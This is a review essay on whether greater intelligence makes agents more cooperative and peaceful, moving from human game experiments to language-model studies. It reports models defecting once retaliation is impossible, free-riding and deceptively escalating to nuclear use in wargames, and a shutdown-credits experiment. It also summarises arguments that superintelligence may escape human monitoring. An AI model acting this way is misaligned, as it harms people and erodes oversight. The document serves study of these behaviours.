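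A few violent years do not prove that a long decline has ended, because the statistical warnings apply to bad years as well as good ones. Pinker could also say that the escalator works over generations and that other forces can outweigh it for a time. But the number of conflicts between states quadrupled in two years, far too quickly for a change in people's ability to reason to explain it. The citizens of the countries involved were as good at abstract reasoning as they had been in 2023, and their governments were mostly pursuing old disputes over territory, security and regional power.

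## Studies of people: cognitive ability, cooperation and support for war

In the historical record, the effects of intelligence are hard to separate from those of alliances, weapons and wealth. Experimenters can avoid much of this problem by putting more and less able people in the same situation and paying them according to how well they do. Surveys of the public and studies of political leaders are more directly related to real wars, but most of them measure education, which is a poor measure of skill at reaching goals.

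### The prisoner's dilemma in the laboratory

The disarmament game described earlier is a prisoner's dilemma, in which disarming counts as cooperating and rearming as defecting. Researchers have had people play such games for money since the 1950s. In *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2019) used a version in which each player earned 48 points if both cooperated and 25 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 50 and the cooperator 12. As in the disarmament game, a player does better in a single round by defecting, whatever the other player does.

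Repeating the game gives players a reason to cooperate. After each round, there was a 75 per cent chance that the same pair would play another, so a game lasted four rounds on average. Two players who always cooperated could expect 4 × 48 = 192 points each. A player who defected in the first round, against someone who then never cooperated again, could expect only 50 + 3 × 25 = 125.

Cooperating first is still a risk. Against a partner who always defects, a player who cooperates once and then retaliates can expect 12 + 3 × 25 = 87 points, 13 fewer than the 100 expected from defecting from the start. Against a partner who cooperates until the other player defects, cooperating first has an expected gain of 67 points over defecting. If every partner is one of these two types, cooperating first gives the higher expected score when the chance of meeting a cooperative partner is above about 16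 per cent.

### Groups sorted by intelligence

In the working-paper version, Proto and colleagues report that 792 University of Warwick students took part across all the experiments. They took a visual reasoning test on the first day and returned two days later to play games. In the main experiment, higher and lower scorers played in separate sessions, usually for 45 minutes, with a new partner for each game. Hardly anyone guessed that the researchers had grouped them by test score.

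Both groups cooperated at similar rates in the first five games. The rates then diverged, eventually reaching 80 to 90 per cent in the higher-scoring group and about 40 per cent in the lower-scoring group. Proto and colleagues estimated that, in the last five games, 44 per cent of the lower-scoring players defected whatever their partners did, compared with 4 per cent of the higher-scoring players.

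The researchers also tried games with different incentives. In the stag hunt, players earned 48 each if both pursued the larger prize, while a player who backed out got a safe 25, so nobody gained by abandoning a cooperating partner. In the battle of the sexes, players earned nothing unless they settled on one of two outcomes. Each outcome paid 48 to a different player and 25 to the other, so the fair solution was to take turns. A new game added a compromise that paid 48 to each, but either player could take 52 by leaving the other with 12.

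| Game | Immediate gain from breaking a good arrangement | Higher-scoring and lower-scoring groups compared |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma, 75% chance of another round | 2 points | 80–90% cooperation against about 40% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, 50% chance of another round | 2 points | Low cooperation in both, apart from one higher-scoring session |
| Battle of the sexes with a compromise | 4 points | Higher scorers compromised more often |
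| Stag hunt | None | Both cooperated early and went on doing so |
| Battle of the sexes | None | Higher scorers took turns sooner, but both then kept to the arrangement |

Higher scorers were better than lower scorers at keeping a good arrangement only when breaking it would bring a small gain now and a larger loss later. Even that condition was not enough if the game was likely to end soon. With a 50 per cent chance of another round, a game lasts two rounds on average, and trying cooperation earns more than defecting only if the chance of meeting a cooperative partner is above about 38 per cent. By the end, only about 23 per cent of players in the lower-scoring group were using a cooperative strategy, so defection was their best choice. In the higher-scoring group the share was about 40 per cent, and cooperation and defection earned almost the same.

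This limits what the experiment implies about war. A country that expects to deal with its neighbour for decades resembles a player in the longer game. But if a country could destroy its neighbour in a single campaign, defecting would end the game, and the neighbour could not retaliate.

### Were the higher scorers kinder?

The higher scorers do not seem to have started out more generous, since they were no more likely to cooperate in the first round, before they had learned anything about the other players. Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether they had cooperated because it was "the right thing to do" or because it made them feel nice. The two groups gave similar answers, though two questions are a crude test of moral motivation.

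A large part of the difference came from mistakes. Lower scorers were more likely to defect after both players had cooperated in a round, although this was not worthwhile under any of the usual strategies. Proto and colleagues compare this with goal neglect, in which a person can state a rule correctly but fails to apply it. Such defections made up only about 2.5 per cent of choices after mutual cooperation, but partners retaliated. If each player defects by mistake in 1 per cent of rounds, a cooperating pair has a 92 per cent chance of getting through four rounds without a defection. The chance falls to 61 per cent if the error rate is 6 per cent.

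When the researchers sorted people by agreeableness, a personality trait that includes trust and altruism, the more agreeable groups cooperated with strangers about 10 percentage points more often in the first round. This advantage had mostly disappeared by the end of the session. People with higher cognitive ability, however, learned more from what happened after the first round. The experiment therefore supports the prudential version of the claim, which requires agents to understand their long-term interests, more than the moral version.

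### When able and less able people meet

People rarely deal only with others of similar ability. In *Intelligence, Errors and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2022) therefore repeated the longer prisoner's dilemma with 214 people in Heidelberg, about half in groups sorted by test score and the rest in mixed groups. Over the first 20 games, the lower-scoring groups cooperated about 22 percentage points less often than the mixed groups, and the higher-scoring groups about 10 points more often. In later games, the mixed groups had roughly caught up with the higher-scoring groups, but the lower-scoring groups were still behind.

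Lower scorers learned to cooperate faster when they played with higher scorers, and they earned more. The higher scorers earned somewhat less than they would have among themselves, but average earnings across all players were higher. In mixed groups, the higher scorers were also less likely to keep cooperating after a partner had defected.

Proto and colleagues explain this with a model of how strategies spread when players make mistakes. A tit-for-tat player copies the partner's last move, so returns to cooperation as soon as the partner does. A grim-trigger player never willingly cooperates again after a defection. If mistakes are very rare, tit-for-tat has the advantage because it allows cooperation to recover. As mistakes become more common, forgiving a partner brings less benefit because the partner may soon make another mistake. Harsher strategies then do better, and if mistakes are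 frequent enough, only constant defection survives. As in Schelling's example of a surprise attack, how peacefully a competent player behaves depends partly on how reliable the opponent is.

The players in Heidelberg did not know one another's scores. *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, by Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues, describes a related experiment that revealed information about players' intelligence. Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell. Higher scorers who knew their partners were less able trusted them less, and in one version of the battle of the sexes game they also tried to force the outcome they preferred. So an intelligent player may be harder to make peace with if it knows it has the advantage.

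### College test scores and cooperation

Jones (2008), in *Are smarter groups more cooperative?*, looked for the same pattern in 36 repeated prisoner's dilemma experiments run at universities between 1959 and 2003. He compared the rate of cooperation at each university with its average score on the SAT, the American college entrance test, which was scored out of 1,600 for most of that period. Students cooperated 5 to 8 per cent more often for every extra 100 points in their university's average score.

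This result covers many more laboratories than the work of Proto and colleagues, but it is weaker evidence about cause. Universities with high average scores also tend to have richer students, who may care less about winning a few dollars or trust their classmates more. The result also compares universities, so it does not show that the most able students at each one cooperated most. Nancy Segal and Scott Hershberger (1999) avoided this second problem by studying individual pairs of twins. The twins in each pair played 100 rounds against each other, and pairs with higher average IQs cooperated more, with a moderate correlation of 0.31. However, twins have unusual reasons to be nice to each other, so the result may not apply to other people.

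Pinker used Jones's result to suggest that a society whose test scores rise, as they did during the Flynn effect, may become more cooperative. The experiments make this plausible for dealings that people expect to continue, but they provide much less evidence about how people treat someone they will never meet again.

### Games played only once

In a single game, players have no retaliation to fear and no long partnership to hope for, so anyone who cooperates must have some other motive. In *Individual Characteristics vs. Experience* (2017), Iván Barreda-Tarrazona and colleagues had participants play ten prisoner's dilemmas, each with a different partner, and then three repeated games of ten rounds. Participants with higher reasoning ability were less likely to cooperate in the single games but more likely to cooperate in the first repeated game. In both cases, they were quicker to make the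 choice that earned them more. More altruistic people cooperated more in the early single games, but high reasoning ability counteracted this effect.

People with higher cognitive ability appear less selfish in other single games. Stephen Burks and colleagues (2009) had about a thousand trainee truck drivers play a trust game, in which one player can send money to another, who then decides how much to send back. Drivers with higher IQ scores sent more as the first player. As the second player, they returned more to people who had trusted them and less to people who had not. A driver who cared only about money would have returned nothing, so the higher scorers were not simply better at maximising their earnings.

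In a dictator game, one player divides a sum of money and the other has no say, so any gift is purely generous. In *Too Smart to Be Selfish?* (2013), Chia-Ching Chen and colleagues found that students with higher scores on the SAT mathematics section gave more, but students with higher university grades gave less. Because these results are mixed, we can't safely predict people's generosity from their cognitive ability.

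Not giving money away is also different from hurting someone. Indrajeet Patil and colleagues came closer to the second question in *Reasoning Supports Utilitarian Resolutions to Moral Dilemmas Across Diverse Measures* (2021). In eight studies, they asked people about dilemmas in which killing or injuring one person would save several others. People who reasoned better were more willing to accept the sacrifice, but reasoning ability was unrelated to how much people cared about harm. Better reasoners were therefore neither more callous than others nor more likely to rule out harming an innocent person. Governments defend many wars by arguing that killing some people will save more, and the same argument was made for the preventive attack on the Soviet Union that von Neumann favoured. Someone who reasons well may be better at spotting false figures in such an argument, but also more ready to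 act on it if the figures look right.

### Education and the Vietnam War

In January 1971, Gallup asked Americans whether Congress should require the government to bring all its troops home from Vietnam by the end of the year. According to the sociologist James Loewen in *Lies My Teacher Told Me* (1995), 60 per cent of people with a college education were in favour, as were 75 per cent of those with a high-school education and 80 per cent of those with only a grade-school education. When Loewen asked audiences to guess the result, most expected support to rise with education. They probably remembered the student protests, but students were a small share of college-educated adults.

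The political scientist John Mueller found in *War, Presidents and Public Opinion* (1973) that better-educated Americans tended to be more supportive of both the Korean and the Vietnam wars. Schooling may not explain all of the difference, because older people, women and black Americans were more likely to oppose the wars, and older and black Americans had on average spent fewer years at school.

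Loewen's own explanation was that schools teach loyalty to the state, and that successful people come to trust a society that has treated them well. Later historical work makes his point about schools more credible. In *Education or Indoctrination?* (2022), the political scientist Agustina Paglayan found that governments in Europe and Latin America often expanded primary schooling after civil wars, and argued that they did so to teach obedience. These governments wanted order at home, so her work does not show that schooling makes people support foreign wars. It shows only that what schools teach may matter more than the ability they develop in students.

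Another explanation is that well-informed people are more likely to adopt the views of leaders on their own side. In *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), the political scientist John Zaller argued that people who follow politics closely receive more messages from politicians and journalists, and accept those that fit their existing loyalties. In the mid-1960s, most leaders of both parties backed the Vietnam War, and support was highest among well-informed people, whether liberal or conservative. By 1970 many liberal leaders had turned against it. Well-informed liberals then did the same, while well-informed conservatives continued to support it.

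More educated people were not always more likely to support war. In January 2003, two months before the invasion of Iraq, Gallup found that people with postgraduate degrees were among the Americans most likely to oppose it. Zaller's theory can explain both cases, because postgraduates leaned towards the Democrats, whose leaders were divided over Iraq. Since 2022, the independent Levada Center has found that Russians who rely on state-controlled television are more likely to support the war in Ukraine than those who get their news online. Television viewers are also older, so the broadcasts may not explain the whole difference.

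Self-interest also mattered. In 1969 the American government began choosing conscripts by a lottery of birthdays. Robert Erikson and Laura Stoker followed men who had been in college-preparatory classes at high school in 1965, and reported in *Caught in the Draft* (2011) that those whose numbers made them more likely to be drafted became more opposed to the war than those with safer numbers. Because the numbers were assigned at random, neither ability nor knowledge can explain the difference.

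People also opposed the Vietnam War for different reasons. In *Two Sources of Antiwar Sentiment in America* (1972), the sociologist Howard Schuman compared residents of Detroit with students at the University of Michigan. The residents who thought the war was a mistake mostly mentioned American deaths and the failure to win, whereas the students were more concerned about what the war was doing to the Vietnamese. Many of the residents would have had little reason to object if the United States had been winning quickly and with few losses. A poll that only counts opponents of a war doesn't show whether they object on practical or moral grounds.

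There is less direct evidence about cognitive ability. Emma Onraet and colleagues (2015) reviewed 67 studies and found that people with higher cognitive ability were slightly less likely to hold right-wing views such as authoritarianism, with a correlation of about −0.20. Authoritarian people tend to support military action more, so higher ability might indirectly reduce support for war. But ability accounts for only about 4 per cent of the variation in those views, and its effect on support for a particular war would probably be smaller.

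Expertise may not make much difference either. Joshua Kertzer's *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (2022) compared 162 pairs of results from experiments run on both political elites and ordinary citizens. The two groups responded more similarly than political scientists usually assume. Kertzer also studied 43 years of foreign policy surveys and found that many differences in opinion between elites and the public reflected basic differences in who belonged to each group, not expertise.

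### Educated leaders

A citizen's opinion rarely decides whether a country fights, so some researchers have studied heads of government. They usually count *militarised disputes*, in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another. Most of these end well short of war.

*Are Western-Educated Leaders Less Prone to Initiate Militarized Disputes?* (Barceló, 2018) examined more than 900 leaders of 147 non-Western countries between 1947 and 2001. Leaders who had attended a university in a Western democracy were less likely to start militarized disputes. The difference remained when Barceló compared leaders of the same country and allowed for other parts of their backgrounds and how they came to power.

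Barceló attributes this to the values and attachments that people form abroad when they are young, not to greater ability. His comparison group included leaders who had studied at home or elsewhere outside the West. If intellectual training were the cause, a degree from Moscow or Cairo should have had much the same effect as one from Paris. Statistical controls cannot rule out every other explanation. A family that sends its son to Oxford may already admire the West. A government that depends on Western aid may both promote people with Western degrees and avoid quarrels that would annoy its donors.

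The level of a leader's education seems to matter less than where the leader studied. In *The Experiences That Matter I*, a chapter of their book *Why Leaders Fight*, Horowitz, Stam and Ellis (2015) found no relationship between education and conflict in data on more than 2,400 leaders in office between 1875 and 2004, though they acknowledge that some people might expect more educated leaders to seek peaceful settlements. Former rebels and leaders who had served in the armed forces without seeing combat were among the most likely to start conflicts. A review of the book, War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*, also reports that education had less effect than these experiences, but notes some unexplained inconsistency in the book's graphs.

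Such data could hide a real effect of education. Most modern leaders are well educated, which leaves little variation to study, and a degree is a rough guide to ability. The countries they lead also differ. Timothy Besley and Marta Reynal-Querol showed in *Do Democracies Select More Educated Leaders?* (2011) that democracies choose more educated leaders. Democracies rarely fight each other, which should make educated leaders look more peaceful than they are. Powerful countries get into more disputes than weak ones, which would make education look more dangerous than it is if those countries also tend to have educated leaders. A finding of no relationship could therefore mean that education has no effect, or that influences like these cancel out.

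### Beyond the human range

The best evidence that cognitive ability brings peace comes from repeated games between people who could punish each other. In *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, Fox and Shulman (2010) consider three ways in which greater intelligence might lead an agent to treat others well: doing so might serve its other goals, it might develop a lasting benevolent disposition, or it might come to value human welfare for its own sake. They argue that these routes are unlikely to make a highly intelligent AI benevolent unless its designers deliberately aim for benevolence. The repeated games mainly support the first route, which depends most on the balance of power. In *Can non-benevolent super-intelligence persist?*, Cannon (2010) reports from a talk by Fox that this kind of benevolence comes from other agents' capacity to monitor, punish and reward, and that humans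 might be unable to do these things to a superintelligence.

In the laboratory game, the advantage of cooperating depends on the partner's ability to retaliate. A student who defects against a partner who can retaliate expects 125 points, compared with 192 from cooperating. If the partner could not detect the defection, or had no choice but to go on cooperating, the student would expect 4 × 50 = 200. The skill at comparing short-run and long-run results that led able students to cooperate would then favour defection. Several AIs of similar power that expected to deal with each other for years would still have a reason to cooperate, but their cooperation would not protect anyone too weak to matter to them.

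The experiments also compared people who had much in common apart from their test scores. Nearly all humans feel some sympathy, care about their reputation and grow up depending on others. An able student who sees that she will earn more by cooperating usually has no strong wish to ruin her partner that might outweigh the money. An AI system with the same ability to plan might have quite different goals, so researchers who want to know how AI systems will behave have to test those systems in such games.

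Human test scores also cover a narrow range. In the Heidelberg experiment, the lower-scoring players had IQs between 76 and 106 and the higher-scoring players between 102 and 127. Extending the trend far beyond those scores would be a guess even for humans. A straight line through Jones's results would eventually put cooperation above 100 per cent. Cooperation might instead level off, or it might fall once some players could outwit the rest. The results of Lambrecht and colleagues give some reason to fear such a fall.

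## Language models: moral reasoning and cooperation as capability grows

Researchers can use language models to test the link between intelligence and good conduct in non-human systems whose ability has risen quickly. If more capable models judge moral questions better, that supports the moral version of premise 1, which concerns accurate judgement. Premise 3 also requires evidence of how the models behave.

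### Moral reasoning or moral vocabulary?

In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026), Kasat, Singh and colleagues scored 13 models on the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six-stage scale of moral development. In one of their six dilemmas, a man must decide whether to steal a drug that would save his dying wife. Someone who says he should not steal it because he would go to prison is at stage 1. Someone who says that society depends on people obeying the law is at stage 4, and someone who argues that life matters more than property is at stage 5 or 6.

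The models ranged from the small Ministral 8B to DeepSeek R1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-235B. The researchers asked them to answer directly, reason step by step, or answer as a moral philosopher, and used other language models to grade the answers. About 86 per cent of more than 600 answers reached the top two stages, compared with roughly 20 per cent for human adults. Larger models scored higher, but Ministral 8B averaged 5.17 out of 6, and size accounted for only about 5 per cent of the variation in scores. Features of the prose, such as complex grammar and densely packed meaning, predicted a model's average score much better than its size did.

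Kasat and colleagues call this "moral ventriloquism". They think training rewards the language of mature moral thought, and models learn the language without the thinking. Their best evidence is that some models, including GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 4 Scout, gave high-minded reasons for choices that fitted a lower stage. The mismatch was smallest in two large *reasoning models*, trained to work through a problem at length before answering. This gives some support to the idea that more capable models connect their reasons to their choices.

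The rest of their case is weaker. They treat each model's similar scores across dilemmas as a sign of rote answers, but a person who applied the same principles to every dilemma would also get similar scores. A machine has no obvious need to pass through the stages in the same order as children. Psychologists dispute Kohlberg's theory, and Kasat and colleagues acknowledge that his highest stages resemble the answers developers reward. A small model already scores above 5 out of 6, so the scale leaves little room to detect improvement.

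Other researchers have had the same difficulty telling good moral reasoning from a good imitation. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) cites Haas and colleagues, who call this the facsimile problem. A model that gives an acceptable answer shows moral performance, but it has moral competence only if it gives that answer for the right reasons.

Tests can also underrate models. In an earlier benchmark, MoReBench, people wrote scoring guides for 1,000 moral cases, and leading models' answers scored poorly against them. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) instead had the models write the scoring guides themselves, and these matched the human guides better than the models' answers had. Many of the remaining differences could arise because moral problems raise so many considerations that two thoughtful people might also list different ones.

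A model's moral judgements also need to stay sound under pressure. *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (2026) tested whether nine models would abandon correct answers when someone pushed them towards wrong ones. More capable models resisted better on factual questions, but not on moral ones. If this is right, a commander could talk a highly capable model out of a sound moral objection about as easily as a weaker one. But before any pressure, the models agreed with the benchmark's moral answers only about half the time, which is close to chance, so either all nine were very poor at these questions or the answer key was doubtful.

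### Similar skill, different cooperation

Cooperation is easier to score, because researchers can count choices without deciding who is right about ethics. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) had 25 models from seven developers play 38 games in 51,906 trials. The games included auctions, bargaining, coordination problems and contests that reward guessing what others will guess. The study's standard prisoner's dilemma had the same payoffs as the disarmament game described earlier. Affonso labelled the options with neutral letters in random order, so that models could not choose an option because it was called "cooperate".

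The models were about equally good at coordination and strategy, with coordination scores all between 0.62 and 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1. But their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. These rates are averages over ten games, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma and three *public goods games*, in which each player decides how much to pay into a fund that benefits everyone. For comparison, people cooperate about 37 per cent of the time in prisoner's dilemmas played once.

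| Models | Cooperation rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, budget | Claude Haiku 4.5: 39.8% |
| Anthropic, frontier | Sonnet 4.5: 69.0%; Opus 4.5: 70.4%; Sonnet 4.6: 70.9%; Opus 4.6: 71.5% |
| OpenAI, small | GPT-4o Mini: 50.3%; GPT-4.1 Mini: 38.5%; GPT-4.1 Nano: 15.1%; GPT-5 Mini: 6.3%; GPT-5 Nano: 1.5% |
| OpenAI, larger | GPT-4.1: 53.7%; GPT-5.3: 23.0%; GPT-5.4: 48.4% |
| Google, Flash | Gemini 2.0: 8.3%; Gemini 2.5: 28.5%; Gemini 3: 56.8% |
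| Google, Pro | Gemini 3: 56.2%; Gemini 3.1: 35.7% |

The remaining models, from DeepSeek, Meta, Mistral and Alibaba, cooperated between 20 and 49 per cent of the time. From one generation to the next, cooperation fell in OpenAI's small models and rose in Google's Flash models. Letting a model reason at length made little difference. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.3 per cent of the time with extended thinking and 39.8 per cent without it, and for Gemini 2.5 Flash the figures were 26.5 and 28.5 per cent.

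Affonso concludes that a model's developer explains more of the differences in cooperation than its size, generation or reasoning ability does. He suggests that the models all learned strategy from similar texts, but learned how to treat others from their own developer's training. He did not test the developer effect formally, and his figures support it only moderately. Grouping the 25 models by developer accounts for about 40 per cent of the variation in their average cooperation rates, but random groups of the same sizes would account for about 25 per cent on average.

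Anthropic's frontier models cooperated about 70 per cent of the time and its budget models about 40 per cent, which is the study's best evidence that greater capability brings more cooperation. But the two groups faced different opponents. The frontier models played only against fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat, and only once in each combination, while the budget models also played against other language models, some of which hardly ever cooperated.

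This matters because both groups respond in kind. After an opponent cooperated, Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8 per cent of the time and Haiku 4.5 68.5 per cent. After a defection, both cooperated only about 5 per cent of the time. Opus 4.6's opponents had cooperated in 72 per cent of the preceding rounds, but Haiku 4.5's in only 50 per cent. If both had faced opponents who cooperated half the time, and had responded at the same rates, Opus 4.6 would have cooperated about 49 per cent of the time and Haiku 4.5 about 37 per cent, shrinking the gap from 32 percentage points to 12. This correction is rough and may be too large, because a model that cooperates more also gets more cooperation from opponents that copy its moves.

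Even the most cooperative models were therefore far from pacifist. A country that behaved like Opus 4.6 would usually leave a peaceful neighbour alone and nearly always retaliate against an aggressor.

### When reasoning leads to free-riding

Some earlier experiments suggested that reasoning makes models more selfish. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compared models from four developers, with and without reasoning. In its prisoner's dilemma, each player could keep 100 points or give them to a partner, who would receive 200. Each model played 100 times.

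| Without reasoning | Cooperated | With reasoning | Cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95 | o1 | 16 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 96 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 3 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 3 | DeepSeek R1 | 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100 | The same model with extended thinking | 96 |

The two models in a pair may differ in more than reasoning, so Li and Shirado also tested GPT-4o on its own and varied how much it reasoned. In a public goods game, its cooperation fell from 96 per cent when it answered at once to 33 per cent when it worked through 15 steps first. This is better evidence than the comparison between models that the reasoning itself reduced cooperation.

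Defecting earns more points in a single game, so o1 made no mistake if points were its goal, but the instructions did not give it a goal. Able people in the earlier experiments cooperated more when a game was repeated, but o1 did not. When groups of four played a public goods game for ten rounds, groups of GPT-4o earned more than five times as much as groups of o1. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than its GPT-4o partners by free riding on their contributions, but total earnings fell as the share of o1 rose. Li and Shirado had told the models only that future interactions were uncertain, so o1 may have treated each round as possibly the last.

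*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used a longer public goods game with seven players and 15 rounds. Each player received 20 tokens a round, and the game multiplied contributions by 1.6 and divided them equally. If all seven shared one fund, each token contributed returned only about 0.23 tokens to its contributor, but everyone would have 32 tokens if all contributed everything. Players could also join a group whose members could reward or punish one another.

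The researchers counted a player as a free-rider if it gave five tokens or fewer. GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B never gave that little, but the reasoning models did so often: o1-mini 69 per cent of the time and o1-preview 51 per cent. In one explanation, o1-mini wrote that giving nothing would maximise its own payoff, since nobody in its group could punish it.

The results for a third reasoning model, o3-mini, do not fit the paper's title. It was a free-rider 7 per cent of the time at low reasoning effort, never at medium, and 30 per cent of the time at high. Its average contribution rose with effort, from 9.3 tokens to 11.1 and then 12.6. The researchers could afford only one run of o1-preview and one of o3-mini at high effort, so the evidence that reasoning corrupts cooperation comes largely from o1-mini.

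*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) takes these and similar studies as evidence that greater capability moves models towards the textbook equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing its choice alone. More recent models don't consistently follow this pattern. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026), De Melo, Feng and colleagues had three reasoning models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2, play 20 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma against scripted partners. All three cooperated in 52 to 57 per cent of rounds, compared with 57 per cent for the older Claude 3.5 and 43 per cent for GPT-4o. The newer models cooperated 91 per cent of the time with generous partners and 18 per cent with exploitative ones.

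De Melo and colleagues also tested whether the models understood the game. In their *harmony game*, each player earns more by cooperating, whatever the other does, so even a selfish player should cooperate. The newer models always did. The older ones, including GPT-4o, cooperated only about 60 per cent of the time, sometimes explaining that they were defecting to match their partner. Some of what looked like generosity or greed in older models may therefore have been confusion. The two generations differ in their training as well as in whether they reason, so the comparison does not show that reasoning alone made the difference.

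### The final round

When players know which round is last, they can defect in it without punishment, and a player who cares only about points should do so. If both players expect this, cooperating in the second-last round cannot win cooperation in the last, so they should defect there too, and so on back to the first round. People do not follow this logic fully, and 10 to 20 per cent still cooperate at the end of such games.

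The models in Affonso's study played a game with a known length of ten rounds. Claude Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 always or nearly always cooperated in the first round, and 56 to 59 per cent of the time in the last. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87 per cent of the time in the first round, 54 per cent in round nine and never in round ten. GPT-4.1's cooperation rate fell from 47 per cent in round nine to 1.5 per cent in round ten, and GPT-5 Nano's stayed below 3 per cent throughout.

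A model's average cooperation rate can therefore hide what it will do when retaliation is no longer possible. A state that followed Gemini 3 Pro's pattern would keep the peace only until its rival could no longer hit back, and then attack, even though the model's overall cooperation rate of 56 per cent would make it look like a fairly good partner.

Affonso thinks that the Claude models may value cooperation for its own sake. He notes that their explanations mention fairness and mutual benefit even in the last round, but he cannot rule out that they fail to reason backwards from the end. They may also have learned that people expect a well-behaved assistant to cooperate. Claude Sonnet 4.5's cooperation rate fell from 61 to 32 per cent in the last round, so the tendency to cooperate is not equally strong in all Claude models.

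De Melo and colleagues saw a similar contrast in their twentieth round. With generous partners, Claude Sonnet 4.6 always cooperated and GPT-5.2 always defected. Gemini 3 always cooperated when the researchers told it that its partner had a good reputation, although in Affonso's study Gemini 3 Pro never cooperated in a last round. Even a model that appears to be waiting for a chance to defect may behave differently in another version of the game.

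In *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, Perrault and Wilder (2026) designed an experiment to separate these motives. They tested GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM 5.3 and Claude Fable 5.1, the newest models in any of these studies. Each model had to earn credits to pay its running costs and would be shut down if it ran out. It chose between packages of tasks that paid different amounts to itself and to another model. Sometimes the other model would never learn of the choice, and sometimes future partners would see a record of it. If a model is generous only when others can see its choice, concern for its reputation probably explains the generosity.

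GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM 5.3 gave more when their choices were public, though neither was purely calculating. Publicity made little difference to Claude Fable 5.1. It generally treated a credit for another model as worth as much as one for itself, and accepted its own shutdown to keep the other running. However, it was more willing to let the other model be shut down if that model spent its spare credits on video games.

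Perrault and Wilder conclude that concern for the other model, not just calculation, explains most of Fable's generosity. They also warn that a change of wording can alter behaviour dramatically. GPT-5.6 Sol would often accept its own shutdown if its "continuation" received 10,000 extra credits, but almost never if its "fork" did, although the two descriptions were otherwise identical.

### What points cannot show

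Students who play games in a laboratory want the money they can win, but a language model has no use for points, and nobody knows whether it wants anything. A model that maximises its points may be treating the game as a mathematics problem, while one that shares them may be treating it as a test of manners. If so, a model's choices would show how it interpreted the task, and it might behave quite differently when the stakes were real.

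Details that should not matter to an agent with settled values can also change how models behave. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) tested 12 models with openly available weights. Swapping the order of two options lowered one model's cooperation by 58 percentage points, but purely cosmetic changes affected behaviour in only 8 of 71 comparisons. In *The Memory Curse* (2026), GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 99 per cent of the time in a prisoner's dilemma when it was given one round of past play, and 25 per cent when it was given 80. Llama 3.3 70B always cooperated, however much history it was given.

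Cooperation can also be wrong, as when two companies fix prices at their customers' expense. A prisoner's dilemma has no third party for the players to harm, and the players don't have to decide whether a war is just. Models come closer to making that decision in simulated crises where they lead countries.

The evidence for premise 1 is strongest where it concerns the agent's own interests, since newer models better understand which choice benefits them. More capable models also produce more sophisticated moral arguments, but whether they judge right and wrong more accurately depends on which answers are counted as correct, and that is disputed. The evidence supports premise 3 less well. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 both played the harmony game perfectly, so both could tell when cooperating would earn them more points. When it no longer would, one kept cooperating with a generous partner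 and the other defected every time. We would expect such a difference if the orthogonality thesis were true, although two models playing for points cannot prove a claim about final goals.

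## Language models in simulated international crises

Simulated crises test the claim more directly than prisoner's dilemmas do, because the models have to decide whether to use force. They also resemble a real use of the technology. The American military reportedly began testing five language models in a simulated conflict in 2023, according to an AI institute at Stanford University (Stanford HAI, 2024).

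In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera and colleagues had each of five models control eight imaginary countries in a simulated 14-day crisis. All five models escalated, sometimes suddenly and in rare cases as far as a nuclear strike. Fujimoto and Benz note in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) that peaceful actions were still more common than escalatory ones. *Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Lamparth and colleagues, compared models with national security experts in a wargame about a crisis between the United States and China, and found that the models could be more aggressive.

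### Three models with nuclear weapons

The most detailed experiment of this kind is Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. One country, Alpha, had more nuclear weapons and better technology, while the other, Beta, had a much larger army. The games used seven scenarios, including a race for rare minerals and a dispute that both countries' allies were watching for signs of weakness.

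On each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then chose a public signal announcing what it intended to do and a private action that it carried out. The two could differ, so a model could bluff or attack without warning. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 actions that ranged from complete surrender through sanctions and conventional war to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Payne gave each action a number for scoring, but the models saw only the descriptions. The side that acted more forcefully gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game outright.

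Payne also built accidents into the simulation. Any action at the nuclear level, even an announcement that nuclear weapons were under consideration, had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of becoming an action one to three steps more forceful. Only the side that had the accident was told that the escalation was unintended.

The table gives the share of each model's games in which it reached each level. A tactical strike hits military forces, while a strategic attack destroys cities.

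| Level reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Tactical nuclear use | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat of strategic attack | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Full strategic war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

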